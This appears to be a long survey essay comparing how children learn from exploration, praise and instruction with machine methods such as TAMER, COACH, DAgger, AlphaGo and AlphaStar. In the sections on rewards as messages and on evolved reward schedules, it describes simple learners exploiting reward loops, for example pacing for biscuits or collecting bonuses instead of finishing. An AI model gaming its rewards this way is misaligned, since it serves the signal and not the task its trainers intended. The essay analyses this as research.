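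Other kinds of exploration don't decline with age. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* reports no age difference in how often young people chose a new option because it was new. In *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood*, Hill, Tripp and colleagues (2025) studied 298 children aged 3 to 17 who had to find a rewarded place to reach for in a video game. Older children varied their movements more after a failure, which helped them learn. Children under about eight failed to learn when they had to choose from a continuous range of places and the reward was unreliable, but did much better with separate targets and reliable rewards.

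### A time for exploring, or a lack of knowledge

Alison Gopnik, who helped compare children with language models, sees exploration as one purpose of childhood. Because adults feed and protect them, children can try unlikely ideas and learn things that will be useful later. Giron and colleagues cite evidence that children notice information adults overlook and learn unusual causal relationships that adults may not consider.

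A simpler explanation is that children explore more because they know less. Someone who estimates a value by averaging everything she has seen moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards her fifth observation, but only a hundredth of the way towards her hundredth. Her learning rate falls even though her method of learning stays the same. She also has less reason to check options she already understands. If this is the whole explanation, an adult in a completely unfamiliar situation should explore like a child.

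Giron's game was new to everyone, and children didn't catch up with adults over repeated rounds, so a lack of practice at the game probably doesn't explain why adults explored less. But adults have decades of experience with situations in which nearby things are similar, such as looking for ripe berries, and may have used that experience in the game. Children's exploration didn't help them in the game, but this is weak evidence against Gopnik's view, because a game of 25 choices can't measure benefits that arrive years later.

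The explanations are compatible, and both predict large changes early in life and small ones later. A better test would be to give children and adults equal experience of an artificial world with unfamiliar rules, then check whether the children still explored more. The experimenter would have to say very little, since instruction can narrow what children explore.

### Evolving a schedule of rewards

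For a machine, engineers can test directly whether motives should change during learning. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with small agents in two grid worlds. In one, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a square. In the other, it had to get through three rooms, using a key for the second door, and pick up a ball. An agent earned a reward for finishing, which was larger if it finished quickly, plus three small bonuses:

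$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 0.003\left[\alpha(t)\,r_{\text{agency}} + \beta(t)\,r_{\text{novelty}} + \gamma(t)\,r_{\text{reactivity}}\right]$$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can change over training time $t$ and are unrelated to the learning rate and uncertainty bonus above. The agency bonus is 1 whenever an action changes the agent's position, its direction or what it is carrying. The novelty bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$ on the $N$th visit to a situation, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. The reactivity bonus increases as the agent gets closer to the goal. The agency bonus stands for a baby's discovery that it can affect things, as in the mobile task, the novelty bonus for an older baby's curiosity, and the reactivity bonus for an adolescent's sensitivity to reward.

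Fifteen numbers described how the three weights changed over training. Four evolutionary search methods each started with a set of random schedules, trained a new agent on every one, and produced variations of those that worked best. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten agents on each method's best schedule and scored them only on the task, with these average results:

| Reward during training | Key and door | Three rooms |
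|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved schedule (L-SHADE) | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved schedule (DE) | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved schedule (CMA-ES) | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved schedule (xNES) | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Equal, constant bonuses | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| Reactivity, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |

The best evolved schedule beat the task reward alone by 11% in the first world and 4% in the second. These gains are small compared with the differences between agents trained on the same schedule. The larger gain is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports no significance tests. One of the ten agents also used the same random seed as the original search, which gives the evolved schedules a slight advantage.

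Every evolved schedule began with novelty as the largest bonus, and none followed the childhood order. But in the three-room world, the search never improved on its first batch of random schedules, and the four methods produced only two different schedules, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba concludes from the zeros that the order of the bonuses matters. But these agents did worse than agents with no bonuses, which suggests the bonuses were too large. An agent can collect the agency and reactivity bonuses at every step, so it may earn more by moving around near the goal than by finishing. The evolutionary search could shrink the bonuses as well as reorder them, and in the three-room world the schedules with smaller bonuses worked better. A fairer test of order would keep the total size of the bonuses the same.

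The childhood order may also be a poor fit for these agents because they have little to discover about their own bodies. A baby has to find out that kicking moves a toy, and later how to stay upright. A grid agent's left turn is exactly 90 degrees throughout training.

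## How people teach with praise, punishment and instruction

By about their first birthday, babies take an adult's reaction into account when they decide what to do. When a baby crawls to the top of the stairs, for example, her mother may smile and hold out her arms, or she may gasp, and the reaction can affect whether the baby goes on. In the staged account, children adjust to other people's judgements later, only after they have learned to imitate and to share attention.

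### Advice at the edge of a cliff

The best-known evidence comes from *Maternal Emotional Signaling* (1985), in which Sorce and colleagues placed 12-month-olds on a "visual cliff", a 30-centimetre drop covered with glass so that the babies saw an edge but couldn't fall. Each mother stood on the far side and held either a happy or a fearful expression, without speaking or gesturing. Of the babies whose mothers looked happy, 74% crossed, while none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid did. The babies seem to have relied on their mothers because they were unsure about the drop. When the drop was only a few centimetres deep, nearly three-quarters of babies didn't look to their mothers, and those who saw a fearful face crossed anyway, according to I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*.

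*Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) points out several problems with this experiment. Eleven of the 17 babies in the fearful group went over the edge onto the glass before turning back, so they would have fallen at a real drop. About 40% of the babies dropped out, perhaps because a mother's frozen face upset them. Most of those who crossed hadn't looked at their mothers first.

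Karasik and colleagues tested 30 babies on a platform with a real drop, adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres, while an experimenter stood ready to catch any who fell. They first found the largest drop each baby could manage. This averaged 12 centimetres for experienced 12-month-old crawlers, but only 5 for 12-month-olds who had just begun to walk. The mothers then encouraged or discouraged their babies at different heights, using whatever words, gestures and expressions came naturally.

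Toddlers of 18 months, who had been walking for about five months, followed their mothers' advice only on steps near the limit of their ability. They walked down small steps and almost never walked off high ones, whatever their mothers said. New walkers, however, walked off the 90-centimetre drop on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them, and on 30% when their mothers told them not to. All the groups hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them, so the new walkers apparently noticed the warnings they ignored.

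Each group had only 9 to 11 babies, but earlier experiments with slopes found much the same. In one, 18-month-olds wore slippery Teflon-soled shoes and began to follow their mothers' advice on gentle slopes they would normally have judged for themselves. Relying on advice only when you can't tell from what you see seems a good way to combine the two sources of information.

A gasp at the top of the stairs warns a baby about what she might do rather than giving feedback on what she has done, so these experiments don't show that one-year-olds learn from praise or disapproval afterwards. But they do show that babies can use an adult's evaluation at 12 months, when they are only beginning to imitate most of the actions that Jones tested. This makes it hard to justify treating sensitivity to other people's judgements as a later stage.

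### Rewards as messages

The right conclusion to draw from praise depends on what the teacher means by it. If a boy gets a sweet for using the toilet, he could decide that toilets are a good way to get sweets, or that using the toilet is the right thing to do. Psychologists have often assumed that rewards teach in the first way, as reinforcement. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) questioned this assumption in *Social is special*, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested it in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, using tasks in which the two interpretations would lead learners to behave differently.

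Suppose a woman wants her dog, Fido, to walk along a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for every step towards the house, including the last one through the door. If Fido takes each biscuit as a sign that he did the right thing, he will soon learn to go straight in. But if he only wants biscuits, he can get more of them by stopping at the doorstep and stepping back and forth for as long as she keeps rewarding him.

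Some simple arithmetic shows how tempting this is. Let each biscuit be worth 1 and each step backwards 0. Going in earns 1 and ends the game. Pacing to and fro earns a biscuit on every second step, which, with a discount factor of $\gamma$, is worth

$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this comes to about 4.7, so a dog that maximises reward never enters the house. He would enter only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.62, which means discounting the future very heavily. His owner could solve the problem by giving a biscuit only at the door, or by punishing each backward step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the punishment would have to be worth at least 0.71 of a biscuit.

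Ho and colleagues found that people easily create such loops. In their first experiment, 39 adults recruited online rated single steps by cartoon dogs on a small grid, from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Of the 39, 36 gave rewards that a dog could exploit by going round in circles. One loop took the dog three steps along the path and then back to the start through the flowerbeds. A dog that walked it would have gained 1.20 on average, even after the punishments on the way.

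In a later experiment, 180 people each trained a virtual dog over ten rounds. There were six kinds of dog. Four maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the latter two reliably learned to go into the house. The others tended to walk up and down the path collecting praise. Simulated teachers who saved their large rewards for the house could train all six, so the task itself wasn't too hard. But people whose dogs collected praise this way didn't cut back on it any more than other people did. Two further experiments of the same size had similar results, including one in which the learners looked like children.

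This is strong evidence that people don't naturally design rewards for a learner that maximises them, but weaker evidence that they intend their rewards as messages. Someone might want to give an incentive and overlook the loophole, as companies sometimes do when they design bonuses, and ten short rounds may be too few to work out why a dog keeps turning back. Neither theory predicted that 16 of the 39 people in the first experiment would mostly reward dogs for being on the path, even when the dogs were walking the wrong way.

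*Punishment* supports the message theory more directly. It reports that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, provided it communicates something. But the participants were all adults, and how they teach cartoon dogs doesn't tell us how real children interpret praise.

### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will say

Standard reinforcement learning is a risky way for a machine to learn from people if they give praise that a reward-maximising learner can exploit. Knox and Stone (2009) had already proposed an alternative called TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A person watches a program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict these ratings and takes whichever action it expects the person to rate most highly.

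In the simplest version, the program updates its predictions as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(h - w\cdot x)\,x$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, and $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number. The predicted rating, $w\cdot x$, is the sum of each number times its weight. The trainer's actual rating is $h$, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the program expects 0.2 and the trainer gives it 1, the error is 0.8, and the weights change so that it expects a higher rating next time. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, since she may have stopped paying attention.

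A fast program may take several actions before the trainer can press a key, so it often isn't clear which one she was judging. TAMER deals with this by making $x$ a weighted average over the last few moments. Each moment is weighted by the probability that the trainer was reacting to it, and anything in the last 0.2 seconds gets zero weight because people can't respond that quickly.

TAMER would avoid Fido's loop because it doesn't add up future ratings. At the doorstep, it would compare a predicted rating of 1 for going in with 0 for stepping back, and go in. This makes the program's task much easier, but the trainer has to do the planning and know which steps lead towards the goal.

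Knox and Stone had nine people train programs to play *Tetris*. By the third game, these programs cleared an average of 66 lines, when most other learning methods would have made almost no progress. The best of those other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In a second task, 19 people trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. Their cars did better than a standard reinforcement learning program over the first five attempts, but the program then caught up. Human feedback therefore seems most useful early on. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) went on to study how a program could learn first from a trainer and later from the task's own reward.

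Engineers had to choose the numbers in $x$ for the original TAMER. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that could work from screen images. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training it to play the Atari game *Bowling*, typically giving about 1,000 ratings. On average, the programs outscored their trainers after seven minutes of training, and six of the nine finished with higher scores than their trainers. Leading RL methods of the time had failed to learn the game well even from tens of millions of steps.

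This is a good example of people judging a performance they couldn't match, but it covers only one game, which suits the method. Trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell, so their ratings came two to four seconds after the throw. They were probably often passing on the score, which is easy when the result arrives that quickly. Judging an early move in a long game of chess this way would be much harder.

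### COACH: judging against current behaviour

TAMER treats a trainer's ratings as though the same action in the same situation always deserves the same one. Knox and Stone suspected that this was wrong, because people probably raise their standards as a learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people online to train a cartoon dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers had programmed all of the dog's behaviour in advance. For two rounds, some people saw a dog that crossed the forbidden squares, some saw one that avoided them but took a detour, and others saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of this round as follows:

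| Behaviour in the first two rounds | What the third round was by comparison | Average rating of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Better | 9.8 |
| Alright | The same | −18.3 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 |

The same step earned approval from people who had seen something worse and disapproval from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed that feedback resembles what RL researchers call the advantage:

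$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy, $\pi$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what it can expect if it follows the policy from state $s$ onwards. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, the middle one has an advantage of about 1 for a learner that almost always picks the worst, so the trainer should praise it. Its advantage falls to about −1 once the learner almost always picks the best, and the trainer should then criticise it.

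Their algorithm, COACH, puts the trainer's feedback $h$ where an RL program would normally use its own estimate of the advantage:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, h\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last term is the direction in which to change the network's settings, $\theta$, to make the action more likely. Praise moves the settings in that direction, criticism moves them the opposite way, and silence leaves them unchanged. When $h$ is 1, this is the same adjustment that behavioural cloning would make if a demonstrator had taken the action. In effect, a program trained with COACH imitates those of its own actions that its trainer liked.

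TAMER and COACH respond differently to faint praise. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball. They trained it with TAMER, giving many quick rewards for staying still that added up to a large total. Later, the robot correctly stayed still and got a single reward. This was less than predicted, so the predicted reward for staying fell below the one for moving, and the robot drove off. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any praise makes an action more likely.

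In the main robot trial, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or travelling between two objects, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that required combining skills. However, the only trainer was one of the paper's researchers, who deliberately used strategies that COACH was designed for. An ordinary user might have found a smaller difference.

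People's feedback doesn't always match the advantage either. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but people in the cartoon experiment rated this dog −18.3. The dog that got worse should have been rated lowest but wasn't, although the difference between those two groups wasn't significant. Ho and colleagues found the opposite error with a dog that had got everything right for seven rounds. People had reduced their rewards by then, but they still gave an average of 0.43 for a correct step on the way to the house, where the advantage would be close to zero. Trainers seem to judge behaviour partly against what they have seen before and partly against what they want, so neither algorithm models them completely.

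The mathematical guarantees for COACH depend on the kind of feedback it gets. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant, E-COACH, converges when a trainer's feedback equals the advantage, but real trainers may not give that kind of feedback.

A later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), combined COACH with deep networks and reduced every rating to −1, 0 or 1. The researchers had to assume that trainers took just over a second to react, compared with 0.2 seconds in the robot trial, so someone has to adjust the assumed delay for each task and trainer.

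Another approach is to work out how a particular person teaches. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that treat feedback as communication and take the trainer's strategy into account. Silence from a trainer who praises every correct action means that something was wrong, while silence from one who only criticises mistakes means that everything is fine. TAMER and COACH learn nothing from silence. Human judgements have since become a standard part of training language models, usually as preferences between two answers.

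### When rewards reduce interest

Rewards can reduce children's interest in things they already enjoy. This challenges the usual assumption behind combining learning signals, that an extra one will help or at worst do nothing. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett worked with preschool children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. When the pens were available again in ordinary play one to two weeks later, the children who had been promised a certificate spent less time drawing with them than the other two groups did.

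The children who got the same certificate as a surprise kept their interest in drawing, so the prize itself can't have reduced interest among the children who were promised it. The promise seems to have changed what drawing meant to them, perhaps from a game into a way of earning something. Simple reinforcement doesn't explain this very well. It predicts that a rewarded activity will become more common, and perhaps return to its usual level once the rewards stop, but not that it will fall below the level of children who never had a reward.

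Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported a similar effect in much younger children in 2008. Toddlers of 20 months who had received a toy each time they helped an adult were later less likely to help than those who had received praise or no response. The toddlers may have inferred from the toys that people help in exchange for something, which they would be less likely to infer from "thank you". But it is difficult to know whether children this young reason in that way, and they may just have been disappointed when the toys stopped.

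These findings suggest that the effect of a reward depends on what else is motivating the learner. Parents can still reward a child who has no interest in a task, since there is no interest to undermine. In a machine, engineers normally add a curiosity bonus to a trainer's reward, and removing one leaves the other unchanged. A cruder version of the problem can still occur when one reward is so large that the others have little effect, as probably happened to the grid-world agents with constant bonuses.

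### When instruction reduces exploration

Teaching can also stop children from finding things out for themselves. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues showed this in 2011 with a toy that had several hidden functions, including a tube that squeaked. An adult told some preschoolers she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. With others, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, or didn't demonstrate it at all. The children she had taught then explored the toy less and discovered fewer of its other functions.

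Bonawitz and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable response to being taught. A knowledgeable teacher who wants to show how a toy works would presumably show everything important, so a child can infer that there isn't much left to find. An accidental squeak doesn't support that inference, even though the children in both groups saw the same thing happen. Behavioural cloning would treat the two demonstrations identically.

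Teaching was a disadvantage in this experiment only because the toy had more to discover. If it had only squeaked, the children who explored less would have saved time. The experiment is therefore a reason to be careful about what a lesson implies, but it doesn't show that adults should leave children alone. Sigaud and colleagues describe a compromise called guided play, in which the child chooses what to do and an adult steps in to make the exploration more productive. They say that education researchers believe this works better than direct instruction or free play, and that AI research has no real counterpart to it. The adult has to keep track of what the child can almost do alone, help with that, and gradually withdraw the help.

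Older learners may find it harder to disregard instruction. In 2015, Johannes Decker, Catherine Hartley and colleagues had children, adolescents and adults play a game in which they learned by trial and error which pictures were most likely to bring a reward. Before the game, the experimenters gave the players false information about one picture. Adults kept favouring that picture even though their results showed it was a poor choice, while children and adolescents relied more on their own experience.

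This fits better with the evidence that people copy useless actions more as they get older than with the idea that children begin by trusting adults and gradually learn to think for themselves. However, the adults' approach was a mistake only because the experimenters had lied to them. Instructions are usually more reliable than a few lucky or unlucky results, so an adult who follows them will normally do well.

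An engineer who combines instruction with trial and error has to make the same trade-off. The toddlers at the drop-off suggest one solution, which is to rely on advice when experience is unclear and ignore it when experience is decisive. The adults in Decker's game had a harder problem, because each result depended partly on chance, so someone who believed the instruction could dismiss a loss as bad luck. A machine that used its instructions to interpret its results could make the same mistake, and further practice might not correct it.

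## Go programs with and without human examples

Engineers have a good reason to combine learning signals that doesn't depend on how children learn. Suppose a lock has four buttons and opens after the right sequence of ten presses. There are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. A learner who finds out only whether the lock opened needs about half a million tries on average, even without repeating any, while a learner who watches the owner open it once can copy the sequence without searching.

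The demonstration can help even if the learner copies it badly. A learner that gets each press right half the time will open the lock about once in 1,024 tries, while one that gets each press right 90% of the time will open it in about 35% of tries. Trial and error can then correct the remaining mistakes, because success is common enough to learn from. The main engineering argument for giving a machine demonstrations before reinforcement learning is that exploration then starts close to behaviour that works.

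A more informative reward would also make the search easier. If the lock clicked after every correct press, and a wrong press didn't reset it, the learner would make at most 30 wrong presses. Demonstrations are therefore most useful when the reward gives little information.

### Compounding error and DAgger

Imitation has its own weakness, because a clone may not recover from its mistakes. If it has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step and can't recover, its chance of completing 50 steps is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. On average, it loses about 19 of the 50 steps, compared with one if it recovered immediately from each mistake.

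Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total penalty over a run of $T$ steps, each of which adds between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's policy is $\pi^*$ and the clone's is $\pi$. The error rate $\epsilon$ is how often the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator encountered. $T$ is squared because the clone has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

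Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects advice about the situations the learner itself gets into. An expert first demonstrates the task, and the engineer trains a clone on the recording. The clone then attempts the task, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The engineer adds these answers to the original data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats the process.

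Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Extra laps by the human expert didn't improve an ordinary clone, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. Its recordings didn't show what to do when Mario was already pressed against one, so the ordinary clone often got stuck, while DAgger's clones learned to get free.

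This is consistent with the more favourable bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, which assumes that the learner can match the demonstrator's policy. The kart's controller probably couldn't, because it was a simple linear formula.

DAgger also has limits. Its guarantee replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total error if the expert takes over afterwards. If even the expert couldn't recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears. The expert also has to be available throughout training. And although the learner practises in its own situations, as in RL, it is still trained to copy the expert's actions, so it can't discover better ones.

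### What each part of AlphaGo added

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves on each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a computer can't check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo combined imitation with trial and error to deal with this.

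The researchers first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong players, using positions from 160,000 games on an internet server. It predicted 57.0% of moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself, using the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, z\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

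This update has the same form as the COACH update, but the trainer's feedback is replaced by the result of the game, $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move in a won game becomes more likely, including the bad ones, so the network needs many games to distinguish good moves from bad. After about 1.3 million games, played in one day, the network beat the imitation network more than 80% of the time.

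Next, they trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. When trained on human games, the network memorised them instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers therefore had the stronger policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. Trained on these positions, the value network had an error of 0.226 on games it had seen and 0.234 on new ones.

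During a match, AlphaGo searched possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the policy network gave a high probability or that had led to good positions so far. To judge a new position, it averaged the value network's prediction with the result of a rollout, a quick simulated game played to the end. It then chose the move it had examined most often.

The researchers tested the effect of removing some of these parts. Elo ratings are based on the results of games between players, and a 230-point lead corresponds to winning 79% of games.

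| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| With a simpler move predictor in place of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

The version without the value network had learned only from human moves, so the 474-point gap between it and the complete program roughly measures what self-play contributed. The complete program beat it in 95% of games. However, every version used human games, so these results don't show how much AlphaGo needed them.

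The two signals were also useful for different things. The search worked better when the imitation network suggested moves, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a range of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. Learning to judge positions worked better with the self-play network's games. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

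### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind then tried to train a Go program without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) say in *AlphaGo Zero* that they did this because human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the full account.

AlphaGo Zero had a single network that suggested moves and predicted the winner. It started with random settings. For every move in a self-play game, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the network, which took about 0.4 seconds. The researchers then trained the network to reduce this loss:

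$$L = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the predicted result, $v$, with the actual result, $z$. The second compares $p_a$, the probability the network gave to move $a$, with $\pi_a$, the probability the search gave it. The last term discourages large settings. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

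The second term is the behavioural cloning loss, with the search as the demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero therefore did learn by imitation, but it imitated a slower, more thorough version of itself. As in DAgger, the demonstrator supplied answers for positions the learner had reached, but unlike DAgger's expert, it improved along with the learner.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The two programs also had different networks, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of learning from human games. When the researchers trained several network designs on the same self-play games, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600.

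AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, although it started from human games and used hand-designed inputs and rollouts. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human examples evidently hadn't limited it to human level. It may have lost to AlphaGo Zero because of the human games, the other differences, or both.

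The researchers also trained an identical network only on human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught program played better within 24 hours of training. According to the paper's table of results, it also ended up predicting the winners of professional games more accurately, with an error of 0.177 compared with 0.207, although the text says the opposite. Predicting human moves and playing well are evidently different goals. However, the comparison doesn't test a network that learns from both human moves and self-play.

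Zhang and colleagues want to combine many kinds of human guidance, but they cite Go as a case in which pure RL beat a mixture of imitation and RL. AlphaGo Zero also didn't need to follow the usual human order to learn the game. After three hours, it greedily captured stones like a human beginner, but it learned to handle ladders only much later, although people learn these long capturing sequences early.

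### AlphaStar still needed human games

AlphaStar, a later DeepMind program, learned *StarCraft II*, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program has up to $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before the game ends in a win or loss. DeepMind thought self-play without prior knowledge would almost certainly fail to find good strategies.

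In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained networks to imitate human players in 971,000 recorded games, then trained them further on 16,000 games won by the very best players. These agents were better than 84% of human players. The researchers then trained them for 44 days against a league of other agents, some of which specialised in finding their weaknesses. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of players.

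Human games helped in three ways. They gave the networks their initial settings. During RL, the agents also paid a penalty when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. Finally, the agents sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which to construct buildings. The researchers added these uses one at a time:

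| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| Same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| Same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was worse than the easiest built-in *StarCraft II* opponent, which scored 418. These tests used one map and one pairing of sides. Training was also shortened, so the gap might be smaller after a longer run.

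In this game, continuing to use human examples during RL worked much better than using them only at the start. Imitation followed by RL was only 84 points better than imitation alone, and keeping a penalty during RL for moving away from human play added another 380. DeepMind's explanation is that ordinary RL concentrates on strategies that are easy to improve and abandons others before the agent has learned to use them.

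### Why Go was different

AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could calculate the position after any move and score a finished game. This allowed its search to improve on the network's first guess and give the network a better move to imitate. This is harder in *StarCraft II*, where much of the opponent's activity is hidden. The difficulty also depends on the number of choices, and a Go player has at most 362 per turn, including passing.

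Both games have clear outcomes, and even a beginner wins about half its games against a copy of itself, so the difficulty in *StarCraft II* is somewhat different from that of the lock. An agent can get stuck in a mediocre strategy. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so it learns from the reward to stop using them. Learning from human games can keep the agent using aircraft long enough to become good at fighting with them.

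Rewards that engineers design by hand can also help a program learn. OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the video game *Dota 2*, learned from such rewards. They can give the program feedback on its progress before the game ends, but the engineers have to know which intermediate steps to reward.

Self-play also produced games quickly. Someone who played eight games of Go a day would need almost 1,700 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero did in three days. A robot can't practise on that scale either, unless engineers have a good simulation, because each attempt takes time and can break something. Other tasks have no clear outcome, so a program learning to write condolence letters can't find out which letter is better by playing against itself. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that skipped supervised fine-tuning, had already learned from human text during pretraining.

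### Games and robots since AlphaStar

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) later trained *StarCraft II* agents only on recorded games, using imitation and forms of RL that need no new games during training. This produced an agent that won 90% of its games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent. Recorded games can therefore supply rewards to learn from as well as actions to copy.

By 2025, some game research had moved on to agents that can play many different games. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced that November, learned from human demonstrations and then practised by itself, with another model setting tasks and scoring its attempts.

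Imitation also remains the usual starting point for robots, as in the gaze experiments by Pani and Yang in 2026. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation learning generally isn't meant to outperform the expert, although some newer methods reduce the expert's influence when demonstrations are poor. Other robot researchers add reward. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described a robot model, π*0.6, that learned from demonstrations, from its own successes and failures, and from corrections people made while it was working. Much like DAgger's corrections, these show the robot what to do in situations its own mistakes have created.

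## Small language models taught with child-like signals

A child learning to talk gets no final score, as a Go program does at the end of every game, but her parents could tell her when she makes a mistake. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether parents do this, and whether it teaches grammar. With small language models, researchers can ask the narrower question of whether such feedback could help a learner that also gets plenty of ordinary language.

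### Whether parents correct grammar

In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon used transcripts of three young children talking with their parents to examine when the parents approved or disapproved. Approval depended much more on whether the child's statement was true than on whether it was grammatical. When one girl said "He a girl" about her mother, the mother agreed. Another child heard "no" after a well-formed sentence that gave the wrong day for a television programme. Brown observed that children nevertheless usually grow up to speak grammatically but not especially truthfully.

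Parents also respond to mistakes less directly. If a boy says "I goed to the park", his father might reply "You went to the park?", which psychologists call a recast, or ask "You did what?" Later researchers found that parents tend to do this more after mistakes than after correct sentences. In 2003, Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark reported this pattern for recasts in five children learning English or French, who sometimes repeated the corrected words. Matthew Saxton and colleagues compared recordings of 12 two-year-olds made 12 weeks apart, and in 2005 linked corrections to later improvement for 3 of 13 kinds of mistake. These studies give limited evidence that corrections help.

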